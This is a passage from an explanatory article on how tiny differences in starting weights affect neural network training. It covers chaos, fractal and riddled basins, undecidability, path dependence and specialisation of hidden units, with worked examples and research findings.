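where θ and θ′ are the two lists of weights. In the two-valley loss, the line from −1 to +1 crosses the ridge, so the barrier is 0.25. A line that stays inside one valley has no barrier. Two networks with a barrier close to zero have what researchers call linear mode connectivity, and Kwok and colleagues treat them as lying in the same basin.

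The main experiments used a version of ResNet-20, an image classifier, with about a million weights, and did three runs for each setting. It trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps and classified about 89 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Changing the starting weights by 0.01 per cent of their size led to a large barrier in the loss between the trained copies. Changing a single weight by a comparably small amount, well below the usual noise from hardware rounding, was also enough. This agrees with the one-bit experiments of Summers and Dinneen, and adds the finding that a barrier separates the copies.

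The sensitivity soon fell. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same nudges after 0.5 per cent of training, or 125 steps, the barriers were much smaller. By the halfway point, noise had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. Summers and Dinneen found a large effect from randomness introduced after 50 passes, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue and compared the networks' predictions, and two networks can disagree about individual pictures even when there is no barrier between them.

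The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2 per cent of ResNet-20's training, so the network became less sensitive while its steps were still getting larger. Large steps alone therefore cannot explain the early sensitivity. A ridge in the loss can also cause sensitivity, because it pushes neighbouring trajectories apart however small the steps are, as in the two-valley example at a learning rate of 0.1. Something similar may happen early in real training, though the experiment does not demonstrate it.

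### Whether the copies differ only in the order of their units

A barrier can exist between networks that compute the same function, for instance if their hidden units come in different orders. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Reordering did not lower the barrier at all, though it should have if the nudge had only shuffled the units.

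Kwok and colleagues think it unlikely that the algorithm missed a better ordering, because the same method somewhat lowers barriers between networks that start from unrelated random weights. They also found supporting evidence in the values that the networks computed just before their outputs, which differed more in pairs with higher barriers. Averaging the outputs of the two ResNet-20 copies improved accuracy more when these values were less alike, as expected if the copies had learned partly different things.

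Raising the learning rate ten times more slowly reduced the sensitivity, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two reduced it further, but nudges at the start still caused barriers. The effects of batch size and weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

### Training that continues from an existing network

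Most practical training now begins with a network that has already been trained. Kwok and colleagues tested how much this earlier training protects against small disturbances, using two runs per setting. It helped image classifiers a great deal. They trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-20, on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, and then trained it further on CIFAR-10. Nudges of up to 1 per cent of the scale of random starting weights then caused almost no barrier.

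In those classifiers, the final weights could still be far apart. The copies finished about 39 apart after a nudge of 0.001 per cent early in the further training, and about 40 apart after a nudge of 1 per cent. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases. Even the smaller nudge therefore led to very different weights, but the copies still ended in the same basin.

Results for language models were mixed. Kwok and colleagues took versions of a retrained BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps into its original training and trained each one further on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, including judging whether a sentence answers a question, the version with the longest original training had the highest barriers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems, it was also more sensitive after longer original training. They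 suggest that long training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. As in the image classifiers, earlier and larger nudges did more damage.

### Whether the growth is exponential

Kwok and colleagues took the name "butterfly effect" from chaos theory, but their measurements do not fit the usual mathematics of chaos. Under a linear approximation of each training step, small differences in the weights can grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the curvature of the loss. In ResNet-20, however, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. Nudges of different sizes also produced nearly indistinguishable curves, whereas under steady exponential growth the curve for a smaller nudge would lag behind that for a larger one. The large effect of a tiny nudge does not by itself establish a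 positive Lyapunov exponent, and Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

Jiménez-González and colleagues did find exponential growth, under conditions that make it easier to see. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 50,890 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Each step used all 60,000 training images, so nothing in the training was random, and the learning rate stayed constant. They altered every starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and tracked the total distance between the original and altered networks. At a learning rate of 10, this distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. Across 50 sets of starting weights, the exponent averaged about 0.68, which means the distance nearly doubled at each step.

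They then measured the share of starts with a clearly positive exponent at different learning rates. It was near zero at low rates and rose to nearly 100 per cent as the rate increased from about 1 to 10. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) present this transition again in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, with five altered copies of each of the 50 starts. They also compress each step's weights into a single number and still find exponential separation. Once nearby runs have drifted apart, the rescaled spacings between their end states follow roughly the same distribution for all starts, so here too the distribution of outcomes can be predictable even when the trajectory is not.

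Training was fastest near the learning rate at which nearly all starts had positive exponents. At a learning rate of about 7.5, the network needed the fewest steps to classify 90 per cent of the test images correctly, while at 20 it learned nothing useful. The pattern recurred in other small networks, including one with 83 weights and one with 789,258, although the larger one only had to reach 30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jiménez-González and colleagues argue that mild chaos helps the network explore before it settles. But a higher learning rate also lets the network travel the same distance in fewer steps, and comparing learning rates cannot separate this effect from any benefit of chaos. The finding therefore shows only that sensitivity and successful learning can coexist.

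The two sets of experiments are compatible. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth at a peak learning rate of 0.1, and the digit network showed none at low rates either. This comparison is only suggestive, because the same learning rate can have different effects in different networks. The two-valley map is chaotic at a learning rate of 2, as is gradient descent near the boundary that Liang and Montúfar analysed. The early steps of the digit network are better described as transient chaos, which is exponential separation that ends when the run settles. ResNet-20 under ordinary settings is extremely sensitive at the start, but nobody has shown that it is chaotic.

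How long differences keep growing is also uncertain. In the digit network, an initial difference grew several hundred million times in about 30 steps, then levelled off because the runs were as far apart as they could get. Repeating the measurement with smaller initial differences would show whether training amplifies them for longer, and so how precisely a forecaster would have to know the starting state.

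## Whether knowing the start more precisely would help

An error in measuring the start matters only if the true start and the measured one lie in different basins of attraction. In the two-valley example at a learning rate of 0.1, the boundary near the middle is the single point 0. Suppose a start is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and +1, and a forecaster's reading is always 0.01 too high. The forecast is wrong only if 0 lies between the true value and the reading, which happens one time in 200. Reducing the error to 0.001 makes wrong forecasts ten times rarer, or one in 2,000.

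Other boundaries give a much poorer return on precision. For small uncertainties, the usual law is

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where ε is the uncertainty in the start, f(ε) is the chance that it changes the outcome, and φ is the uncertainty exponent. Halving that chance means shrinking ε to (1/2)^(1/φ) of its size.

| φ | Uncertainty that halves the chance of a mistake | Chance that remains after a millionfold gain in precision |
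|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of the old one | 1/1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/1,000 |
| 0.08 | about 1/5,800 | about 1/3 |
| 0.01 | about 1/10³⁰ | about 7/8 |
| 0 | none | all of it |

### Smooth and fractal boundaries

*The End of Classical Determinism* (Sommerer, 1995) illustrates the case φ = 1 with a particle that moves with friction in a landscape of the same two-valley shape. The particle may cross the ridge several times before it comes to rest, so the starts that lead to each valley form alternating bands, but the edges of the bands are smooth curves. To measure the exponent, one places many pairs of starts a distance ε apart, follows every run to its end, counts the pairs that end in different valleys, and repeats this for smaller ε.

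Having many bands does not by itself lower the exponent. Gradient descent in the two-valley example has infinitely many bands just inside the limit of about 4.6, where a run jumps back and forth over the ridge before it settles. Each band is about a fifth as wide as the one before, so the few widest take up nearly all the space, and φ is still 1.

A fractal boundary has detail at every scale. Its exponent φ is below 1 and equals d − D, where d is the dimension of the space and D is the dimension of the boundary, which measures how densely the boundary fills the space around it. A smooth curve in a plane has dimension 1 and therefore an exponent of 1, while a curve that almost fills the plane has a dimension near 2 and an exponent near 0.

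In their factorisation problem, Liang and Montúfar estimate that a penalty on large weights produces a boundary of dimension 1.249. By this relation φ is about 0.75, so cutting the uncertainty in the start to 40 per cent of its original value halves the chance of a mistake. With the penalty, a successful run ends at either the nearest or the farthest of the best solutions, and near the boundary a tiny change in the start can switch it from one to the other.

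The best-known pictures of fractals in neural network training are in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024). Sohl-Dickstein kept the starting weights and the data the same and varied the settings. His network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights, and in the basic version it trained on 272 random examples for 500 full-batch steps. He plotted the learning rate of one layer against that of the other and coloured each point by whether training converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary between convergence and divergence about 50 times, doubling the magnification and computing a new picture of almost 17 million points each time.

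New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment, including one without curved activation functions, one with a single training example and one with random batches of 16. Another version used the mean of the starting weights as one axis, so the boundary can also be fractal in a property of the start. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports fractal-like boundaries in small models similar to today's language models, gives the range of Sohl-Dickstein's dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98. If the same relation holds for settings, φ ranges from 0.83 down to 0.02. At 0.02, halving the chance of a mistake would take about 10¹⁵ times the precision.

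Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he notes that some stretches of the boundary between successful and failed training can't be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the second layer learns, and training becomes linear regression, which has a simple exact solution. The fractal detail also appears only at the boundary. An engineer can set the learning rate exactly and keep away from the boundary, though the best settings usually lie close to it.

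A fractal boundary of this kind has zero volume, so almost every start is surrounded by a region, perhaps a tiny one, in which all starts have the same outcome. We can therefore still predict the outcome if we measure the start precisely enough.

### Basins full of holes

In a riddled basin, any region around a start that leads to attractor A, however small, has part of its volume leading somewhere else. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (2022) assigns riddled basins an exponent of 0. The exponent measures how quickly mistakes become rarer as precision increases, and by this measure riddled basins are the most unpredictable. Mathematicians call two basins intermingled when each is riddled with holes that lead to the other.

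Knowing the start more precisely still helps somewhat. A theorem of Lebesgue's implies that if a basin has volume, then around almost every start in it, the share of nearby starts with the same outcome approaches 100 per cent as the neighbourhood shrinks. The chance f(ε) therefore approaches zero as the uncertainty does, even for riddled basins. But for those basins it may fall extremely slowly, and no measurement of finite precision can rule out the other outcome.

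Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that this is how neural network training behaves. They begin with a network of two hidden units and four weights,

f(x) = ½[v₁ tanh(√2·w₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2·w₂x)],

and train it on eight random examples, using all eight at every step. Nothing in the training is random once the start is fixed.

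Starts in which the two units have equal weights form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. Units that start equal stay equal, so a run that begins in this plane never leaves it. Because the units use the hyperbolic tangent, there is a second such plane, in which one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's. Most random starts lead to one of these two planes, but at large learning rates some runs diverge.

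At a large enough learning rate, the weights keep moving chaotically around an attractor in the plane and never settle. In the October 2025 version of the paper, which used a learning rate of 2.5, the Lyapunov exponents along the plane were 0.156 and 0.026, so nearby trajectories separate. The exponents for directions leading out of the plane were −0.065 and −0.205, so on average runs outside the plane move toward the attractor.

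This attraction is weak, and it varies as the weights move. When Ly and Gong divided a long trajectory into stretches of 32 steps, runs near the plane moved away from it in 25 per cent of the stretches, compared with 0.8 per cent for stretches of 512 steps. The attractor also contains repeating trajectories that spend too much time in the regions that push runs outward. A run that starts close enough to one of these is pushed away from the plane and ends up elsewhere. The starting points of such runs form wedges that touch the plane at the repeating trajectory. Other runs enter these wedges later, and their starting points form more wedges, which touch the plane at points throughout the attractor. The basin therefore has holes everywhere, at every scale.

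To measure the exponent φ, Ly and Gong drew 10,000 starting networks equally far from both planes for each value of ε. They made a copy of each network with every weight changed by at most ε, then trained both for 1,000 steps. In the latest version of the paper, φ is about 0.080 at a learning rate of 2.7. Riddling depends strongly on the learning rate. There was none at 0.1, and at 1 only parts of the basins were riddled.

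Such a network can compute the same functions in either of the two planes a run might reach. Flipping the signs of both weights of one unit turns one plane into the other without changing the function, so every network in the first plane matches a network in the second with the same outputs. The four-weight experiment shows that the final weights can be hard to predict, but finding out whether the networks also behave differently would take a separate test.

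### Tests on deeper networks

Ly and Gong then trained tens of thousands of networks to look for the same pattern in deep learning. Their main test used a 12-layer image classifier, reduced to 12,036 weights, which learned to recognise handwritten digits although half of the training labels were wrong. Every run used the same batch order. During training, some units in the last hidden layer shrank towards zero, and they classified each run by which units had vanished after 30 passes through the data.

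They mapped the outcomes over a grid of 255 by 255 starts, training a quarter of the networks and filling in the rest by symmetry. The map contained 1,772 outcomes, mixed so finely that it looked like noise. Some of these outcomes may again be the same network with its units in a different order. Excluding the runs in which all the weights shrank towards zero, the networks classified 97.6 per cent of the test images correctly on average, with a spread of 0.5 points.

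To measure the exponent φ, they trained 1,000 randomly altered copies of one starting network for each value of ε and compared the destinations of random pairs. Across ten orders of magnitude in ε, φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 on both a central processor and a graphics processor. The runs on the central processor repeated exactly from the same start, so variation in the arithmetic cannot explain the result. When they changed a single bit of the starting weights, 60.7 per cent of the networks reached one particular destination. For two such networks chosen at random, the chance that exactly one reaches it is 2 × 0.607 × 0.393, or about 48 per cent.

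The later version of the paper also measures churn, the share of test examples on which two finished networks give different answers. Fitting the same power law to churn gives a functional uncertainty exponent. For the digit classifier trained without wrong labels, this exponent was 0.02 ± 0.01 over six orders of magnitude, so knowing the start a million times more precisely would reduce churn by only about a quarter. At the very smallest changes, churn dropped abruptly to zero. Ly and Gong attribute this to floating-point errors, presumably because the computer rounded the changes away and the two starts became identical.

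They found a similar pattern when they further trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. With 50 pairs for each size of change, the functional exponent was −0.001 ± 0.004 over ten orders of magnitude. Knowing the start more precisely would therefore hardly have helped to predict either network's answers.

Small learning rates removed most of the effect. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cut churn in the digit classifier trained without wrong labels from 3.5 to about 0.4 per cent. In BERT, a rate 500 times smaller than the usual one cut churn from 27 to 0.1 per cent. Ly and Gong suggest that good performance and reproducibility may conflict, because the learning rate that performed best in their main test also produced basins that looked riddled. This trade-off is a conjecture, since the digit classifier trained without wrong labels showed no such conflict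 and the small rate for BERT was below the best-performing one.

### What a flat curve can show

Riddled basins would produce a chance of a mistake that stays the same over ten orders of magnitude, but ordinary chaos can produce one too. For example, under the two-valley rule at a learning rate of 2, each step triples the error in the start. The valley the run is in after 1,000 steps changes at only finitely many starting points, so the boundary is smooth and φ is 1. Yet anyone who measured f(ε) on a computer would find about one half at every precision they tried, because the chance of a mistake begins to fall only when the error in the start is smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁷⁷.

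The digit classifier trained for about 14,000 steps, long enough for differences to grow in this way. Ly and Gong acknowledge that further training would change their map of destinations, although accuracy had already levelled off. Their measurements therefore show that more precision did not help over the range they tested, but not that the basins have holes at every scale. The same applies to Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments, which Ly and Gong cite as a sign of riddling.

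The case for riddling is stronger in the four-weight network because measurements of the attractor support each step of the argument. But the exponent for that network changed between versions of the paper. In October 2025 it was 0.0126 ± 0.0002, so halving the chance of a mistake would take almost 10²⁴ times the precision. With the revised value of 0.080, it would take 5,800 times. If a forecaster improved the precision from two decimal places to sixteen, about as many as a 64-bit number can hold, the chance of a mistake would fall by a third under the old exponent, but to about a thirteenth of its original value under the new one. A large gain in precision would therefore help noticeably for the smallest network.

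The revision's conclusions are also more cautious. The October 2025 version stated that the basins of deep networks are riddled and that it is undecidable which network a training run learns. The revision describes the results for deep networks as signatures "consistent with riddling" and mentions undecidability only "in idealized dynamical systems".

### Whether the outcome can be undecidable

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. This definition is too strict to be useful when the start is given by real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Even in the two-valley example, an algorithm that reads the digits of the start one by one would never finish if they were all zeros. *Undecidable long-term behavior in classical physics* therefore allows an algorithm to fail on a set of starts with zero volume, since a random start almost certainly lies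 outside that set. The two-valley question is decidable by this standard.

No algorithm can decide which starts belong to a riddled basin, even if it is allowed to fail on a set of starts with zero volume. An algorithm has to answer after reading finitely many digits, but starts that agree in all those digits can still lead to different outcomes, and the starts it fails on have more than zero volume. Parker (2003), in *Undecidability in Rn*, proves that sufficiently riddled sets are never decidable in this sense. He also shows that for many of them, an algorithm's mistakes can be confined to as small a volume as one likes. An algorithm that is wrong once in a trillion random starts may therefore exist even where a perfect one does not.

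Undecidability can also occur when the start is known exactly and has a short description. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed this for a single particle bouncing between mirrors. His construction imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with finitely many internal states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step, the machine reads one symbol, may change it, and moves one place left or right along the tape.

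Moore encodes a Turing machine's tape in the digits of the particle's position. Curved mirrors stretch or squeeze the incoming paths, which shifts the digits left or right, and each mirror also changes a few digits near the decimal point. A finite number of mirrors is enough for any Turing machine. The particle enters a certain region exactly when the machine halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts for all machines and starting tapes.

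This differs from chaos. In a simple chaotic system, someone with enough digits of the start can look up the answer. In Moore's systems the digits are all known, and nearby trajectories typically separate more slowly than exponentially. But even if the particle hasn't entered the region after a million steps, it might still do so later. Moore writes that the best anyone can do is simulate the system and see what happens, a property the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

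Moore called his examples somewhat contrived, but physicists have since connected undecidable problems with a growing number of physical systems, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). In *Robust Non-Computability of Dynamical Systems and Computability of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Graça and Zhong (2024) construct a smooth system with a stable resting point whose basin no algorithm can compute. The basin remains non-computable when the system's rule changes slightly.

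### No shortcut is different from no answer

None of these theorems makes the result of an actual training run undecidable, because they assume infinitely many digits or an endless tape. A computer has finitely many states. For example, the 12,036 weights of Ly and Gong's digit classifier, at 32 bits each, have 2³⁸⁵¹⁵² possible settings. The run stops after a planned number of steps, and anyone with the exact start and the same fixed arithmetic can repeat those steps to get the finished network.

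Even if the program ran forever, its long-term behaviour would be decidable in principle, because a deterministic program with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. That could take far longer than the age of the universe, so the answer may be out of reach in practice. Ly and Gong followed a run of the four-weight network that moved around the attractor for about 94,000 steps and then suddenly diverged, so someone who stopped after 90,000 steps would have been wrong about where it was heading.

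It is still an open question whether anyone could predict the finished network with less work than training it. In October 2025, Ly and Gong wrote that there is no shortcut and that one has to follow the run to its end. Riddled basins do not imply this, because they rule out forecasts from a rounded start but not from the exact start. Sensitivity does not rule out a shortcut either, since the two-valley rule at a learning rate of 2 is chaotic and still has an exact formula. Undecidability would rule out a single method that works for every possible start and any length of run, but not a fast method for the networks that engineers train.

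In practice, the lack of a known shortcut still seriously limits forecasts, but only those of the exact destination. For the starts in Ly and Gong's map, a few trial runs would have been enough to predict an accuracy of about 97.6 per cent, though nobody could predict which of the 1,772 destinations a new start would reach.

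## How learning makes early chance permanent

Growing differences explain why two training runs separate, but not why they stay apart. In the two-valley example, the shape of the loss keeps each run in its valley. Learning can also keep runs apart, because past events can change the odds of later ones. A system is path-dependent if its outcome depends on what happened along the way, not only on its rules and general conditions.

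### The Pólya urn

The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3.

The probability of a series of n draws depends only on how many reds it contains, not on their order. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Each series with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such series, so the probability of drawing k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k. After 100 draws, each count of reds from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101. A fair coin is far more predictable, since 100 tosses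 give between 40 and 60 heads about 96 per cent of the time.

Each urn's share of red still settles toward a final value, with each new ball changing the share less as the balls accumulate. This final value differs from urn to urn. If an urn now holds r red and b black balls, its final share of red has mean r/(r + b) and standard deviation √(rb/(r + b + 1))/(r + b). The table gives this standard deviation for evenly split urns.

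| Draws so far | Balls of each colour | Standard deviation of the final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 51 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.016 |

The first draws determine most of the outcome. On average, n draws remove n/(n + 2) of the initial variance in the final share, which is half after two draws, 83 per cent after ten and 98 per cent after a hundred. Even someone who understands the urn perfectly can only say before the first draw that all final shares are equally likely, but after 100 draws anyone can make a good forecast by counting the balls.

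Two variations on the urn are useful for thinking about networks. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the standard deviation of a colour's final share is only about 0.05, so chance affects the outcome much less. If the odds of drawing a colour are proportional to the square of its count, one colour eventually gets every draw, but chance still determines which colour it is.

### How hidden units divide the work

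In a network, a small initial lead can last even if nothing random happens after the start. Suppose two hidden units should together pass on their input x unchanged. Each has an incoming and an outgoing weight, both equal to u, so it contributes u²x. The error is e = 1 − u₁² − u₂², and with the loss ½e², a step of gradient descent changes each unit's weight by

u → u + 2ηeu.

Each unit's correction is proportional to its weight, so the unit that is ahead receives the larger one. If the weights start at 0.02 and 0.01, the first stays twice as large as the second throughout. Both stop growing when the error reaches zero, at about 0.89 and 0.45, and from then on the first unit supplies 80 per cent of the output. As in the ordinary urn, any split is possible, and the starting weights determine which one the network keeps.

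With three equal weights in a row, each unit contributes u³x, and the step becomes u → u + 3ηeu². The larger unit now also grows by a larger percentage at each step. From the same start and with small steps, the first weight ends close to 1, while the second grows only from 0.01 to about 0.02 and contributes less than a hundred-thousandth of the output. The first unit removes the error before the second can learn much, similar to how one colour takes over the urn with squared odds.

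Physicists studied such competition in the 1990s with a "student" network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Vicente and Caticha, in *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks*, describe plateaus where learning stalls because the student's hidden units are still too alike. Learning resumes when the units diverge. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) gives an example in which two of the student's units end up imitating one teacher unit and two others imitate another. The plateau's length depended on the logarithm of the variance in the units' initial resemblance to the teacher. The delay near the ridge in the two-valley example was also logarithmic.

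Hidden units don't always specialise. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analyse a network with two hidden units and no curved activation functions as a race between two pathways. A pathway's speed depends on

√(4s² + λ²),

where s measures how strongly the input predicts the output, and λ is the square of the outgoing weight minus the summed squares of the incoming ones. Training leaves λ unchanged. With s = 1, raising λ from 0 to 4 makes this quantity about 2.2 times larger. As the faster pathway explains more of the data, it leaves less for the slower one to learn. If it finishes before the slower one has started, one unit does all the work, and otherwise they share it.

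Earlier work had linked specialisation to the shape of the activation function. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that produced specialisation in a network where it had seemed absent and prevented it in one where it had seemed typical.

The starting weights can determine which unit specialises when all the units initially compute the same thing. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) examines this in units that pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. An incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 have the same effect in such a unit as weights of 1 and 6. But gradient descent changes the incoming weight at a rate proportional to the outgoing one, so the incoming weight changes faster in the second case.

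Wang starts eight units with identical functions, each contributing an eighth of the output. If their weights are also scaled alike, they stay identical and share the learned feature equally. If one unit has a large outgoing weight and the other seven have small ones, that unit learns the feature and the others' contributions fall to zero. Both trained networks compute the same function.

Wang proves that the slower units don't catch up later if the difference in scaling is large enough, the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve, and the start is not too far from the target. As the leading unit fits the target, the error shrinks exponentially. The same error drives the other units, so the total distance they can still move is tiny, however long training continues.

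Competition may not be needed for specialisation itself. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model that ignores interactions between neurons, a neuron with a random start almost surely specialises.

### Clock and pizza

Early differences would matter more if they led networks to solve a task by different methods. The best-known test case is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two main algorithms among the networks that arranged the numbers in a circle.

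The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and checks which slice of the circle it lies in. On an ordinary clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1, and both midpoints lie in the direction of half past twelve. 6 + 7 also gives 1, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, so the pizza algorithm assigns each answer a pair of opposite slices.

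Midpoints near the centre make this method less reliable. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge, but that of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way, so its signal is almost four times weaker. For opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre itself and points nowhere. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c show the same difference:

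clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs and w sets the angle between neighbouring numbers. Networks make up for the weak spots by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, one circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of inputs, and three together for 91.4 per cent.

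Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which method a network learns by adding a setting that controls how much of a transformer's normal attention is replaced with constant attention. Networks tended towards the clock when attention was mostly normal and towards the pizza when it was mostly constant. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention before they switched to the clock. The researchers suggest that attention makes multiplication easier and that wider linear layers favour the pizza.

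According to the paper's abstract, small changes in the starting weights can also change which algorithm a network learns. But the main experiments varied the attention setting, and sometimes the width, from run to run, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed. The two algorithms were also not the only outcomes, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

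### Whether the two algorithms are really different

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes the distinction, treating both solutions as versions of one general method. Each group of neurons uses one frequency, which determines the order of the numbers on its circle, and narrows the answer to a set of candidates. The network combines several frequencies to single out the correct answer. The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and many different choices of frequencies work.

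In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, also trained to add modulo 59. According to the appendix, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs, though the main text seems to give 703 as the total. The first-layer representations of the supposed clock and pizza designs were almost indistinguishable. Even Zhong and colleagues' published clock network contained the disc of midpoints expected of a pizza network. The only design that differed clearly received the two numbers side by side, without adding them or passing them through attention.

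This undermines the claim that networks with normal attention add angles directly at that stage. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared still differ, since the strength of the correct answer varied much more with the distance between the inputs in one than in the other. Whether they use different algorithms depends partly on how finely one distinguishes algorithms. Either way, the evidence links the differences mainly to the design of the network and only weakly to chance.

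Chance plays a clearer part in which frequency each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies and ends with only one. That frequency tends to be the one that starts out strongest and whose incoming and outgoing waves are best aligned. Better alignment makes a frequency grow faster, and greater strength improves its alignment.

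Their equations for early training show why one frequency comes to dominate. Once its waves are aligned, a frequency grows at a rate proportional to roughly the square of its strength. Suppose two aligned frequencies start at 1 and 0.9. When the first reaches 100, the second has reached only about 8. Under exponential growth, it would have reached 90. Someone who reads the starting weights can therefore often predict which frequency will dominate without training the network.

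The network as a whole is easier to predict than its individual neurons. All 11 possible frequencies appeared among the 512 neurons, in similar strengths and with evenly spread phases, so the effects of which frequency won in each neuron averaged out. He et al. explain how a neuron ends up with its frequency, but not why a network learns the clock algorithm or the pizza algorithm.

### Recipes that erase the start

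Some training setups preserve the effect of a network's starting weights, and others erase it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and varied the overall size of its random starting weights, with ten seeds per setting. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128, the networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images at every setting. Yet average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this gap.

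With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap shrank to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned standard recipe closed it. A penalty on large weights helps because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. One setting reduced the gap to 0.3 points. In that setting, the shrinking alone would reduce the starting weights to less than 1 per cent of their original size over 300 passes, so the finished network's weights would come almost entirely from the gradients.

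But the starting point can still matter indirectly, because it affected those gradients. Das and colleagues measured whether the size of the starting weights affected average accuracy. A training recipe can erase that effect even though different seeds still produce different networks. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, for instance, runs with similar accuracy produced networks that labeled many pictures differently.

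### Critical learning periods

A critical learning period is a time early in development when a temporary disturbance does permanent damage. For example, a cataract in early childhood can leave the affected eye with poor vision even after surgeons remove the cataract. Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported a similar effect in artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019).

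Researchers trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data, as many as a network trained only on sharp pictures received. If the blur lasted for more than about 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered. After 140 blurred passes, its final error was about 18 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the network trained only on sharp pictures. Early training on upside-down pictures did no comparable harm. These pictures keep the fine detail that blurring destroys, so the network can still learn to use it.

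The experiment shows that later training on good data may not undo early learning, although the blur was a planned change to the data, not chance. The critical period was also far longer than the early phase in which Kwok and colleagues found networks most sensitive to a single nudge. The two findings are compatible because the blur affected every step while it lasted.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) reports critical periods even in networks without nonlinear activation functions. They trace the effect to competition between sources of information, which resembles the way hidden units compete to remove a shared error. Learning from one source first reduces the pressure to learn from the other.

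### When behaviour selects the data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the experiments described so far, a system's early mistakes change which examples it sees later, because it learns from the results of its own actions.

Suppose a program has to choose repeatedly between option A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and option B, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. It tries each once and from then on always chooses the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails on its first trial and B succeeds. A's average is then zero and B's will always be above zero, so the program never tries A again. At least one run in five therefore settles permanently on the worse option, however much more experience the program gains with B. Occasional random choices would lead the program to try A again and correct its estimate, which is one reason engineers build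 exploration into such systems.

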